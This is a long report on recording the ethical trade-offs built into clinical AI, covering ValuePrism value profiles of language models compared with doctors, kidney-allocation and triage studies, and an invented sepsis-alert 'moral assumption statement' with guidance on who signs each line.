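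The anorexia case shows why such tests are necessary. After 24 hours the young woman was eating no more than before, although her weight had been stable since admission. Among clinicians, 47% favored respecting her refusal and 53% favored preventing harm with a feeding tube. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with some recommending forced feeding, some deferring to her refusal, and others suggesting watching and waiting. Some also mentioned legal liability, a concern that protects the hospital more than the patient and falls under none of the four principles of medical ethics.

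A hospital could therefore get a different recommendation by buying a different model. But one case can't show whether a model generally puts safety ahead of autonomy, because a detail such as the woman's stable weight may have changed the answer. A label requires many cases and a method for finding the pattern in the model's answers.

Participants at a RAISE conference in Maine worked on a framework for testing the values of clinical AI in September 2025, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics. According to Basu's summary, RAISE conceded in its proposal for VIM labels that no existing organisation had the expertise to run them and that no data existed to fill them in.

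### From choices to a value profile

ValuePrism is the most developed attempt to supply such data, and several of its creators also worked on the VIM label. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. The parents want every treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue ventilation, or to remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care.

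OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and doctors reviewed 110 of them. They rejected 60, often because the answer depended on clinical evidence or the dilemma was a false one, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. In January 2026 the team gave each case to 12 models ten times, which produced 6,000 answers. One of the 12 was GPT-5.2, so it was tested on cases it had helped to write. Twenty-five US doctors also answered each case once.

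For each case, ValuePrism tags both options on each of the four principles. An option that promotes a principle scores +1, one that violates it scores −1, and one that does neither scores 0. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference between −2 and +2. Each case must involve at least two principles, and neither option may have all the advantages.

The table applies the method to a case like the feeding tube. The tags and weights are invented.

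| Principle | Feeding tube | Respect the refusal | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Violates (−1) | Promotes (+1) | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Beneficence | Promotes (+1) | Neutral (0) | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonmaleficence | Promotes (+1) | Violates (−1) | +2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Justice | Neutral (0) | Neutral (0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to −0.5. ValuePrism treats this total as the log-odds of choosing the first option, where p is the chance of that choice:

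ln(p / (1 − p)) = sum of (difference × weight)

The odds are therefore e^−0.5, or about 0.61, and p is 0.61 / 1.61, or 38%. In a real analysis the weights are unknown, so software searches for the four weights that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases.

The 38% roughly means that, across many different cases with the same tags, the model would choose the first option in about 38% of them. It doesn't mean that the model's choice in a given case would change from one day to the next.

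Finally, ValuePrism converts the weights into a value profile, a set of percentages that add up to 100. It divides each weight by 0.262, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each answer by the sum of all four. The weights in the table become 64% for autonomy, 20% for beneficence, 9% for nonmaleficence and 6% for justice, which add up to 99% because of rounding. Chandak and colleagues found the 0.262 by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and checking which number recovered those priorities best.

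Readers of a label could easily misinterpret these percentages. In the example, the weight on autonomy is 1.6 times the weight on beneficence, but autonomy's percentage is more than three times beneficence's. The conversion also preserves only the differences between the weights. If every weight in the table were higher by 2, the profile would be the same, but the chance of recommending the feeding tube would rise from 38% to 82%. The profile alone is not enough to predict a choice, so a label should give the weights along with the percentages.

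### What the models chose

In 80% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The doctors were much more divided, with a kappa of 0.244 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means everyone agrees). In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. The models were almost as consistent on these cases as on the ones where doctors agreed.

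In a separate test of three models, rewording a case changed the recommendation in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing a statement about values, for example by saying that the patient preferred the other treatment, changed it in 23%. Chandak and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models respond more to values than to wording, but about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the reversal.

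The written explanations do not show this rigidity. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both options equally. A doctor who read one would find arguments for each side and could assume that the model had almost given the other answer, although it might give the same one every time.

The table shows the profiles for the pooled answers of the doctors and for four of the models.

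| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat (DeepSeek) | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the doctors is substantial in practice, but far smaller than a comparison of 6% with 44% suggests. Suppose one option is a step better than the other on beneficence and a step worse on autonomy. With the fitted weights, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose that option in about 65% of such cases and the doctors in about 47%. If the options differed by two steps on each value, the figures would be 78% and 44%.

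Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from the doctors' pooled profile, and compared this with the distances of individual doctors. Eight of the 12 models were within the distance that included 95% of the doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, each gave autonomy a weight between 6% and 13%.

An overall distance can hide a tendency the models share, because it treats differences on every principle alike. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than most of the doctors did. Gemini 3 Pro gave it the most weight of any model, but 17 of the 25 doctors gave it more. Six of the models gave it less weight than any doctor did. A hospital told only that a model was within the physicians' range would not learn this.

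How unusual the models appear also depends on the statistical method. A second analysis, which estimated all the profiles together, found at least an 85% probability that eight of the models lay outside the doctors' range, twice as many as in the first analysis. One reason is that it used ten answers per case from each model but only one from each doctor, which made its estimates of the models' profiles more certain. But ten nearly identical answers contain little more information than one, so this analysis may exaggerate how much the models differ from the doctors.

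*What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that some models "significantly underweight patient autonomy". "Underweight" is the right word only if the doctors gave autonomy the right weight. They were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, who each gave about an hour. No patients answered the cases, and doctors in other countries might have chosen differently. The panel provides one comparison, but a VIM label would also need to compare models with these other groups before anyone could say whose priorities a model shares.

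Doctors can also disagree about the tags. Eight doctors who had helped build or approve the cases tagged them again without seeing the original tags. Their alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.527. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all. In the feeding tube example, one doctor might say the tube prevents harm, and another that forcing it on her does as much harm as it prevents. Changing that tag from "promotes" to "neutral" lowers the chance of recommending the tube from 38% to 31%.

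Such changes affect some conclusions more than others. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of the models by distance from the doctors changed much less. The claim that a model is further from this panel than most can therefore go on a label with some confidence, but the claim that it puts beneficence first is much less secure. The finding about autonomy should be treated with the same caution because it rests on the original tags.

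ValuePrism also leaves out compromise. When the team removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time, but they were given no others. In the anorexia case, some models suggested watching and waiting, and a doctor might spend another hour talking to the patient. A ValuePrism profile describes what a model does when a decision can't wait and there is no third option, which is true of only some consultations.

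### One model in place of many doctors

The doctors answered each case only once, so nobody knows whether they would have repeated their choices as reliably as the models did. A single doctor may be just as predictable, but when a hospital adopts a language model, one model's choices can replace those of many doctors.

Suppose 55% of doctors would recommend surgery for a certain condition and 45% would recommend waiting. If 1,000 patients each see a different doctor, about 550 will be advised to have surgery and 450 to wait. If all the doctors follow one model that always recommends surgery, all 1,000 will be advised to have surgery. A second opinion won't help much if the second doctor uses the same model. This can happen even when the model's profile is well within the range of the doctors' profiles, because the model is only one point in that range.

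Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 models were less varied than the doctors. The average distance between two profiles was 0.100 for the models and 0.114 for the doctors. But a patient normally gets advice from whichever model the hospital has bought, which can narrow the range of value priorities behind that advice. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". The study did not measure whether doctors or patients follow the advice, and the narrowing would be weaker if they often overruled it.

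If doctors differ out of habit, a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty, and a single model would remove some of that luck. This is a good argument for uniform advice only if the model changes its recommendation when patients want different things. Otherwise it also removes differences in treatment that reflect what patients want.

A hospital could consult several models instead, but a panel of models would probably disagree less often than a panel of doctors. On individual cases, pairs of models agreed 60% to 92% of the time, and pairs of doctors 38% to 82%. The statement would need to record which models the panel included and how it counted their votes.

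Kidney allocation offers a second test of how models handle disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of the human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from each model. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did.

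Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with repeated answers from one model, arguing that this is the right comparison for a system that answers the same question for everyone. Their argument is convincing for allocation. If people disagree about who should get a kidney, a model that always picks the same patient makes the question look settled.

The models also applied stricter rules than people did. In a larger set of comparisons, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually put age first but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. All of these models are now old, and the scenarios left out medical matching, so the results don't describe how any current model would allocate organs.

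They do expose a weakness in value profiles. Under ValuePrism's weights, enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, but a rule such as "always choose the younger patient" allows no such exchange. Fixed weights also simplify how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Ten used cut-offs or otherwise gave a factor more weight in some cases than in others, four changed their minds during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their decisions. A label could partly allow for this by listing the cases where the model's choice differed from what its weights predict.

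Further training can make a model's choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them then predicted 77% of those people's other decisions, up from 58%. After similar training that included the option to express doubt by flipping a coin, the models began to flip it, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had preferred to flip.

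### Steering by prompt

Developers and hospitals can also change a model's priorities without retraining it, by writing a prompt, the instructions it receives along with the question. In an early demonstration, the growth hormone case from 2024, GPT-4 reversed its advice when its role changed from specialist to insurer. Yu and colleagues note that the drug's manufacturer could also have given it instructions. Unlike the model's default priorities, a prompt has an author who chose its wording. It can therefore have an ordinary entry in the moral assumption statement, with the rejected wordings, the reason for the choice and the name of whoever approved it.

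A prompt may not work as intended. *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, an article in Harvard Magazine, describes an experiment in which Isaac Kohane looked at 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should have priority, and asked three models to do the same. He then gave the models some of his decisions as a guide. GPT-4 moved closer to his judgement and became more consistent, while Claude moved further away and became less consistent. The models have changed since then, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

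The most important instruction may be a statement of what the patient wants. Basu gave four models two vignettes with statements of patient preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the preference every time, but their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of aggressiveness. The shift was in the direction the patient wanted in 62.5% of the relevant trials for Gemini 3 Pro and in all of them for DeepSeek-R1.

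A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, since some preferences should make little difference to some recommendations. Basu's study was also a pilot in which the models rated their own aggressiveness. Even so, the results suggest that a model saying "I have considered your wishes" isn't evidence that the wishes had any effect. The models' scores with no stated preference also varied by specialty. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. There was only one case of each, so the difference could reflect the particular patients, but it is a reason for a label to report results by specialty.

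Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer a measure that fits more easily into a statement, because it uses the same ratio of harms as an alert threshold. For 1,248 versions of emergency cases, they asked each model, in separate queries, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. They compared the answers to estimate the probability at which each model began to send patients to hospital, and from that how much worse it considered a missed emergency than a needless visit.

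As with a sepsis alert, the ratio of the two harms sets the threshold for sending a patient to hospital. A patient with a 12% chance of needing emergency care should go if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, but not if it is only five times as bad.

When the prompt stated no priority, the models' ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and they changed with the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A hospital that lowered this setting to save money could change how many emergencies its tool misses, even without changing the prompt.

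Yamin and colleagues then told the models which ratio to use, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely, as did the DeepSeek models with reasoning on. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but less than instructed, especially at the extremes. If a hospital writes "a missed emergency is ten times as bad" into its prompt, the entry should record both that instruction and the ratio the tool applies in tests.

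A poor choice of priorities can look like a lack of medical knowledge. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, recognised only about 48% of emergencies in test cases and needlessly sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly ran on, was good at ranking the same cases by urgency. When they told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless visits.

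Priorities do not explain the whole failure, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same low rate of needless visits. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in question was no longer available and its instructions were secret.

The recovered ratio is also limited because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. A model that overestimates every risk will send many patients to hospital even if it weights the two errors equally. The ratio describes how a model acts on its own estimates, so the entry should also report how many emergencies the model missed and how many needless visits it recommended.

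### How long a label stays valid

A profile can be out of date within months. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about double that of GPT-5.2, and its weight on justice was 5.9%, down from 14.2%. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. It fell just inside the doctors' range, whereas GPT-5.2 had been the furthest outside it. A hospital that upgraded from GPT-5.2 but kept the old label would have given its staff the wrong information.

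Old model versions can also become unavailable, as 2 of the 12 had when Chandak and colleagues wanted to repeat the test without the instruction to choose. Anyone who disputed the labels for those two could not have rerun the test, which is a reason to keep the original answers along with the results.

The prompt also limits what a label covers. ValuePrism instructed each model to act as an experienced physician and pick one of two options. A hospital product may add pages of instructions, local guidelines and the patient's record, any of which could change the model's priorities. The deployer therefore has to test the product as its staff will use it. This need not be expensive, since testing one model takes 500 queries and the fees for all of ValuePrism's experiments came to a few thousand dollars.

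An entry based on the July test might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What we tested | GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 July 2026, with ValuePrism's standard prompt; 50 dilemmas, ten answers to each |
| Consistency | The same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 46 of the 50 dilemmas |
| Value profile | Beneficence 68.7%, nonmaleficence 13.3%, autonomy 12.0%, justice 5.9% |
| Comparison group | 25 US doctors, mostly from academic centres: beneficence 28.6%, nonmaleficence 14.8%, autonomy 43.7%, justice 12.9%. No patients took part. |
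| Main doubts | Doctors disagree about the tags; every case had only two options |
| When to test again | After any change to the model version, the prompt or the reasoning setting |

The 50 ValuePrism cases are public, so outsiders can check the work, but reusing them becomes a problem because they can end up in the training data of later models. A developer could also train a model to answer these cases as the doctors did without changing its advice on anything else. Goldberg and colleagues recommend replacing the cases periodically and logging how tools behave in real use through a proposed system called MedLog.

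Doctors have to review new vignettes, and a panel has to answer them, before any comparison is possible. If a model's profile then changes, the cause could be the model or the new vignettes. To tell which, testers would need to give the old and new vignettes to the same version of the model and keep some of them secret from developers.

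## Writing the statement and deciding who signs it

A target, an alert threshold and a language model's value profile need different tests, but the results can all go into one form with a line for each trade-off. The entries so far have five parts. A statement in daily use needs a few more so that staff know which version a line describes, whose views the decision-maker heard, and when it is due for review.

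| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Choice | What the model or the hospital does, in words a ward nurse would understand |
| Alternatives | Options that someone considered or tested, or "none considered" if that is the truth |
| Effect in numbers | What each option does to patients and staff, including those who lose under the chosen one |
| Reason | Why the decision-maker accepted that loss, including any reason to do with money or staffing |
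| Decided by | The name and role of a person who could have chosen differently |
| Consulted | The people asked, and any affected group that nobody asked |
| Version | The version of the model or of the hospital's settings |
| Review | A date, and any event that would bring it forward |

### A completed statement for a sepsis alert

The statement below is for the invented hospital used earlier to explain thresholds. The hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom develop sepsis. The statement combines some fields to fit on one page. A real statement would give names as well as job titles.

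*Illustration only: sepsis alert for general wards. All organisations, figures and dates are invented. Counts are per year unless stated.*

| Choice | Alternatives | Effect in numbers | Reason | Decided by (consulted) | Version; review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: find sepsis earlier with an automatic alert | More frequent checks by nurses | Alert: 358 nursing hours. Extra checks: 6,000 hours; cases found not estimated | We could not recruit enough nurses | Chief medical officer (ward managers; no patients) | Settings 3; Dec 2027 |
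| Target: suspected infection with organ failure | Billing codes; doctors' review of every record | Of 100 cases confirmed by doctors, our label found 86 and billing codes 62 | A full review cost too much | Developer's clinical lead (two intensive care doctors) | Model 2.1; June 2027 |
| Data: records from four city hospitals | Add two rural hospitals | Model catches 72% of cases in city hospitals, 63% in a rural one | Rural records lacked hourly blood pressure | Developer's head of data (no rural staff) | Model 2.1; June 2027 |
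| Explainability: complex model that lists three main factors | Points score that a nurse can add up | With equal false alerts, the complex model catches 360 cases and the points score 330 | We judged 30 cases worth the loss of clarity | Developer's product lead (12 nurses) | Model 2.1; June 2027 |
| Threshold: alert at a score of 30; mute repeats for four hours | A score of 25 or 40; no other muting period | At 30: 360 caught, 140 missed, 1,070 false alerts. At 25: 400, 100, 1,900. At 40: 300, 200, 570. Effect of muting not measured | Nurses can answer four alerts a day; the board declined to fund 218 more hours for a score of 25 | Chief nursing officer; finance director (ward nurses, patient council) | Settings 3; Mar 2027 |
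| Ages: one threshold for everyone | Lower threshold under 65, higher from 65 | Catches 74% of cases from age 65 and 67% under 65. Separate thresholds: 7 more caught under 65, 7 fewer from 65, 40 more false alerts | We had no evidence that a missed case does more harm at one age | Sepsis committee (patient council) | Settings 3; Mar 2027 |
| Response: a nurse sees the patient within 15 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor | Alert the doctor directly | In an eight-week pilot, nurses did not pass on 6 of 55 correct alerts | One doctor covers six wards at night | Chief nursing officer (night doctors and nurses) | Settings 3; Mar 2027 |

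*Signed for the developer (target, data, explainability): clinical director, 3 November 2026. Signed for the hospital (goal, threshold, ages, response): chief medical officer, 24 November 2026.*

Some of the most useful cells record what is still unknown. The statement shows that nobody has measured the effect of the muting rule, so the hospital knows what to test next, and a rural hospital considering the model can see that it should run its own trial before buying. The threshold line also gives critics a specific decision to dispute, because it records that the board declined to fund the 218 nursing hours needed to catch 40 more cases, or about five and a half hours per case.

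### Who signs which line

*Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS* (Liedtke and Langanke, 2026) offers a way to work out who should sign. It describes responsibility as a relation with seven parts: the person or institution responsible, the act or omission they answer for, the affected people they answer to, an authority that can impose sanctions, the standard applied, the extent of the responsibility, and the period it covers. On this account, a person is responsible only if they acted voluntarily, had enough information, had alternatives, and were capable of deciding and answering for the decision.

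These preconditions determine who signs most of the statement. The developer signs for the target, the data and the training, because a hospital usually can't change them. The hospital signs for the threshold, the workflow and the response to alerts, which depend on wards the developer has never seen. But a chief nursing officer who has only the supplier's recommended threshold lacks the information to sign for it, so the developer must first provide counts at several thresholds. If the supplier has locked the threshold, the supplier should sign that line too, because the hospital had no alternative. A hospital that could have changed the default but kept it signs for that choice.

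The "extent" in Liedtke and Langanke's scheme matters when something goes wrong. If the alert misses a patient who scored 28, the hospital's threshold of 30 partly explains the miss. If the patient scored 3, no workable threshold would have flagged them, and an investigation should start with the developer's lines in the statement. Liedtke and Langanke argue that current systems cannot reflect on moral questions, so responsibility stays with people. Neither organisation can therefore write "the algorithm" under "decided by". When software picks a threshold by formula, whoever accepted the result signs for it.

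It also helps to separate the people who supply the evidence from the person who checks it. The sample version table in CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025), for a model that predicts asthma attacks in children, lists a reporter at an outside consultancy and a reviewer at the Mayo Clinic, each with a job title, a date and a note of the evidence they handled. A separate reviewer is most valuable when a hospital builds its own model, since a single organisation then signs every line.

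Sometimes no one is in a position to sign the statement. In *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, Char describes plans for a model related to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Stanford Health Care had no response team for the condition, so no clinical service "owned" its management, and interviews with staff found no clear use for the model. The "Response" entry in such a model's statement would be blank, which is a good reason to stop development.

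### When the hospital changes a setting

Suppose the hospital raises the threshold from 30 to 40 for three months in winter, when it is short of nurses. At the yearly rates in the statement, it will miss about 15 more cases and avoid about 125 false alerts. The change affects who bears the errors as much as the original decision did, even though someone on the ward might see it as a software adjustment. It therefore needs a new line in the statement, signed at the same level as the old one.

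The hospital should keep the old line, give the new one its own version number and end date, and recount the errors on its own patients once it has enough patients to do so. The end date matters because temporary settings are easy to forget. The developer's lines stay unchanged, but the hospital needs to tell the developer about any setting outside the range the developer tested.

If the developer updates the model and version 2.2 gives patients slightly higher scores than version 2.1, a threshold of 30 will produce more alerts even though the hospital has changed nothing. Every figure in the hospital's lines on the threshold, ages and response then needs checking before the new version goes live.

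Moving a model to another hospital is also a change of setting. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the example of a system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic. Its predictions may be less accurate there because the patients differ. If it was designed around the research hospital's resources, it may also recommend a poor use of the clinic's more limited ones. The response line in the illustration is based on a nurse being able to reach any patient within 15 minutes. A clinic with one nurse at night could use the same threshold and still make a different trade-off.

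### Finding the disagreements worth recording

Model cards and datasheets have had room for ethical considerations since 2018, but Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues point out in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) that neither explains how to find them. They cite research in which technical staff struggled to say what an ethical issue was. A team asked to list its ethical trade-offs is therefore likely to list only a few.

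Char's method avoids the word "ethical" until the end:

1. List everyone the model affects, by looking at where people design it and where they will use it.
2. Find out what each group values and what it wants from the model.
3. List the decisions that go into designing and using the model.
4. Ask how each group would make those decisions, and note where the answers conflict.

Char calls these conflicts "values collisions" and expects ethical problems to emerge there. The method also gives a workable test for the statement, which needs a line for any decision that two affected groups would make differently. A note in the model card will usually do for decisions everyone would make the same way, although agreement among the people interviewed can also mean that the team left someone out.

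Char and colleagues tried the method at Stanford on a model that predicts which patients are likely to die. Clinicians were to use it for advance care planning, in which patients discuss the treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers interviewed 17 people, including the model's designers, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients, and found five collisions:

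- how staff should introduce the model's output into end-of-life care
- who should receive the predictions
- which harms were worth accepting for which benefits
- whether the designers had a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians, meaning a duty to put their interests first
- whether and how to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage

In response, the design team set three priorities. It would look at other ways to fit the model into clinical work. It would make clear that it had evaluated the predictions only for identifying patients who needed advance care planning, not for other purposes related to death. And it would shield the research from scrutiny until studies of its outcomes were complete.

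An account that Char quotes shows why the second priority, a limit on use, matters. Someone was asked to predict which patients would die within 24 hours, so that those patients could be placed under observation instead of admitted and their deaths would not count as hospital deaths. The person who told the story felt sick at the idea. A limit on use protects patients from this only if it is specific. "For advance care planning only; not for decisions about admission" would rule out the request, but "use with clinical judgement" would not.

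The conflict over who receives the predictions has no obvious solution. A teaching handout by DeCamp (2025), in *Ethics and AI in Healthcare*, sets out several positions on a "high risk mortality" flag. One patient wants to know about the tool before anyone uses it. Another view is that the flag is no different from the analytics a hospital already runs in the background. A third is that anyone should be able to see the flag, but only when needed, perhaps after "breaking the glass", which means taking a deliberate step to open restricted information.

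Who sees the score also affects who can act. *Using AI to Empower* (2022) describes AI-supported workflows in which staff who were not doctors could take the lead on advance care planning and on getting more help for deteriorating patients. The AI's risk assessment also reduced disagreements within care teams. This helps a nurse whose concerns a doctor might otherwise dismiss. But reducing disagreement could do harm if the disagreement was about what the patient wanted, because a risk score gives no information about that.

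The interviews also raised a problem with the prediction target. Char lists a separate conflict between patients and designers in cases where the prediction is right but advance care planning is inappropriate. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in palliative care, similarly notes that developers of mortality models usually neglect whether the risk of death is an acceptable proxy for palliative need. It adds two more gaps, which are whether a prediction could become self-fulfilling and who is responsible for a false positive.

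Two of the five collisions fit the template less easily than the others. The dispute over fiduciary duty is about whom the designers answer to, so it belongs with the signatures. Shielding research from the press is itself a trade-off, since it protects an unfinished study but keeps the public from seeing the model's problems early. A hospital could reasonably delay publishing a statement to protect the study, but its oversight committee should have the full text from the start.

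Seventeen interviews about one model can show that people disagree, but not how many share each view or whether the exercise improved care. Char lists two open questions, whether teams act on the recommendations and whether the recommendations help health systems or patients.

Interviews also take time, and a small team may need a quicker method. Yurrita and colleagues arrange values in a circle, with related ones side by side and competing ones opposite each other, so that a team that emphasises one value can look across to see what it may be giving up. They intend the circle to start a discussion among people with different stakes in the system, because some criteria exclude each other and have to be negotiated. *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that without such deliberation, engineers may decide trade-offs arbitrarily or without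 being well informed.

### Bringing in an ethicist, or describing the team

Two other proposals focus on the people who build a model. *Embedded ethics* recommends that an ethicist work with the developers throughout a project, exchanging views with them regularly and dealing with problems as they arise. The ethicist should understand both the technology and the clinical field, state which ethical theory they are using, and justify their positions by reference to the project's goals. The paper also advises the team to settle at the outset who makes decisions. This takes little effort and makes a statement much easier to write, because the team won't have to work out a year later who decided on the target.

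Embedded ethics improves decisions while the model is being developed, which a form filled in at the end cannot do. But a hospital that buys the finished model still needs a written account of those decisions because it took no part in them. The embedded ethics guidance asks teams to consider how to make their analysis transparent within the limits of confidentiality and intellectual property, and a moral assumption statement is one way to do that. The statement should list the ethicist under "consulted" unless they had the power to decide, so that "our ethicist approved it" isn't used in place of a reason.

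Another approach, the Team Card, records who the makers are. In *Introducing the Team Card*, Modise and colleagues (2025) propose that it list the team's roles, expertise, institutions, locations and identities, and discuss how members' backgrounds may have shaped the work. The sample card describes the 16 people who wrote the proposal. Twelve are clinicians, engineers, data scientists or a combination of these. Most are affiliated with US institutions, and the group acknowledges that its members' education and ties to prominent hospitals may have made them too favourable to medical AI.

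Such a card can help explain why nobody questioned an assumption. For example, a team whose members have never struggled to get a doctor's appointment may readily accept medical spending as a measure of need. But a hospital could not learn from the card alone that the model predicts spending, and a team with very different members could make the same choice because the data were convenient. Modise and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that teams also document why they defined the problem as they did and why they chose their proxies. That part of the card overlaps with a moral assumption statement.

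Modise and colleagues acknowledge that the card is voluntary, relies on self-reporting, has no standard format, and may expose team members to stigma or tokenism. The group that wrote the sample card also found that its social diversity did not automatically produce different ways of thinking, which took deliberate work. A reader therefore can't assume that someone on a diverse team raised the relevant objection. For most hospitals, a full "consulted" field will be more useful than the card, because an entry such as "no rural staff" identifies a gap in the sepsis model without publishing anyone's ethnicity or sexual orientation.

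### Four kinds of bad entry

The bad entries below and their repairs are invented, but a supplier could submit any of the bad entries without saying anything false. The first three are for the sepsis alert, and the last is for an alert that warns of falls.

| Fault | Bad entry | Repaired entry |
|---|---|---|
| Principles without a cost | "Our threshold reflects our commitment to beneficence and nonmaleficence." | "We alert at 30, not 25. This spares nurses 830 false alerts a year and misses 40 more cases." |
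| No reason | "After consulting clinical staff, we selected a threshold of 30." | "We selected 30 because nurses can answer four alerts a day. The board declined to fund the 218 extra hours that 25 would require." |
| Risks in place of choices | "The model may perform less well in younger patients." | "We use one threshold for all ages, which catches 67% of cases under 65 and 74% from 65. Separate thresholds would narrow the gap but miss 7 more older patients." |
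| Copied text | Falls alert: "We accept many false alerts because a missed case can be fatal and a check takes minutes." | Falls alert: "After an alert, staff often keep the patient in bed, which weakens them. We accept up to 6 false alerts to prevent one fall, fewer than for our sepsis alert." |

An entry that names only principles usually doesn't say who is worse off because of the choice. Writers can check for this by asking who would object to the entry. Nobody would object to one that only names beneficence, but a patient whose sepsis went undetected might well object to one that records a threshold of 30.

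A missing reason is harder to notice when the entry describes how the decision was made. The phrase "after consulting clinical staff" shows that a conversation took place, but the staff may have argued for a different figure. The "consulted" field should therefore record any objection that the decision-maker overruled.

Existing forms encourage the third fault. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* groups questions about risk with "other ethical considerations", and a supplier used to such forms will naturally answer a question about ethics with a list of risks. A risk becomes an entry once the writer adds what the team could have done about it. If the team could have done nothing, the risk belongs in the model card.

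Companies with several products may be tempted to copy text from one statement to another. Some copying is harmless, since two alerts may share a target or a dataset, but the reasons rarely transfer as well. In the falls example, the supplier copied a sentence about a quick bedside check, but a false alert about falls can restrict a patient's movement for days. A reviewer can test an entry by replacing the product's name with a competitor's. If the entry still sounds true, it probably lacks the figures or circumstances that would make it useful.

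### Judging a statement without a shared standard

An entry that avoids these faults is informative, but someone still has to judge whether the choice it records is acceptable. Liedtke and Langanke argue that responsibility depends on a standard shared by the decision-maker, the people affected and the supervising authority, and they doubt that these parties have enough in common. Patients, clinicians and institutions draw on religion, tradition, emotion and intuition as well as argument, and these may give them no common scale for weighing considerations. Without any shared standard, moral responsibility is reduced to legal or procedural responsibility, and a signature on a statement would show only that someone had completed the form.

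Danks and London raise a related difficulty about bias. They define it as deviation from a standard, so the same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They suggest that developers of a model for allocating health care might deliberately train it on data that reflect a fairer population than the real one. This would make the model statistically biased in order to make it morally unbiased. The sepsis alert has the same ambiguity. Its single threshold is fair if the standard is equal treatment for patients with equal scores, but biased against younger patients if the standard is catching an equal share of cases at every age. Readers learn little from an entry that calls the model "unbiased" unless it names the standard.

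Some values are also difficult to write down. A family may want a dying relative to be spared one more blood test but be unable to say how many missed infections that is worth. DeCamp's handout quotes a warning that AI won't remove the uncertainty from ethical decisions at the end of life: "There is no app for ethics." A field called "effect in numbers" can make this worse, because it draws attention to whatever the hospital already counts. Yurrita and colleagues similarly criticize audits for tending to neglect values that are hard to quantify. The field should therefore accept entries in words, such as "Patients told us that night-time checks frightened them; we have no figure for this."

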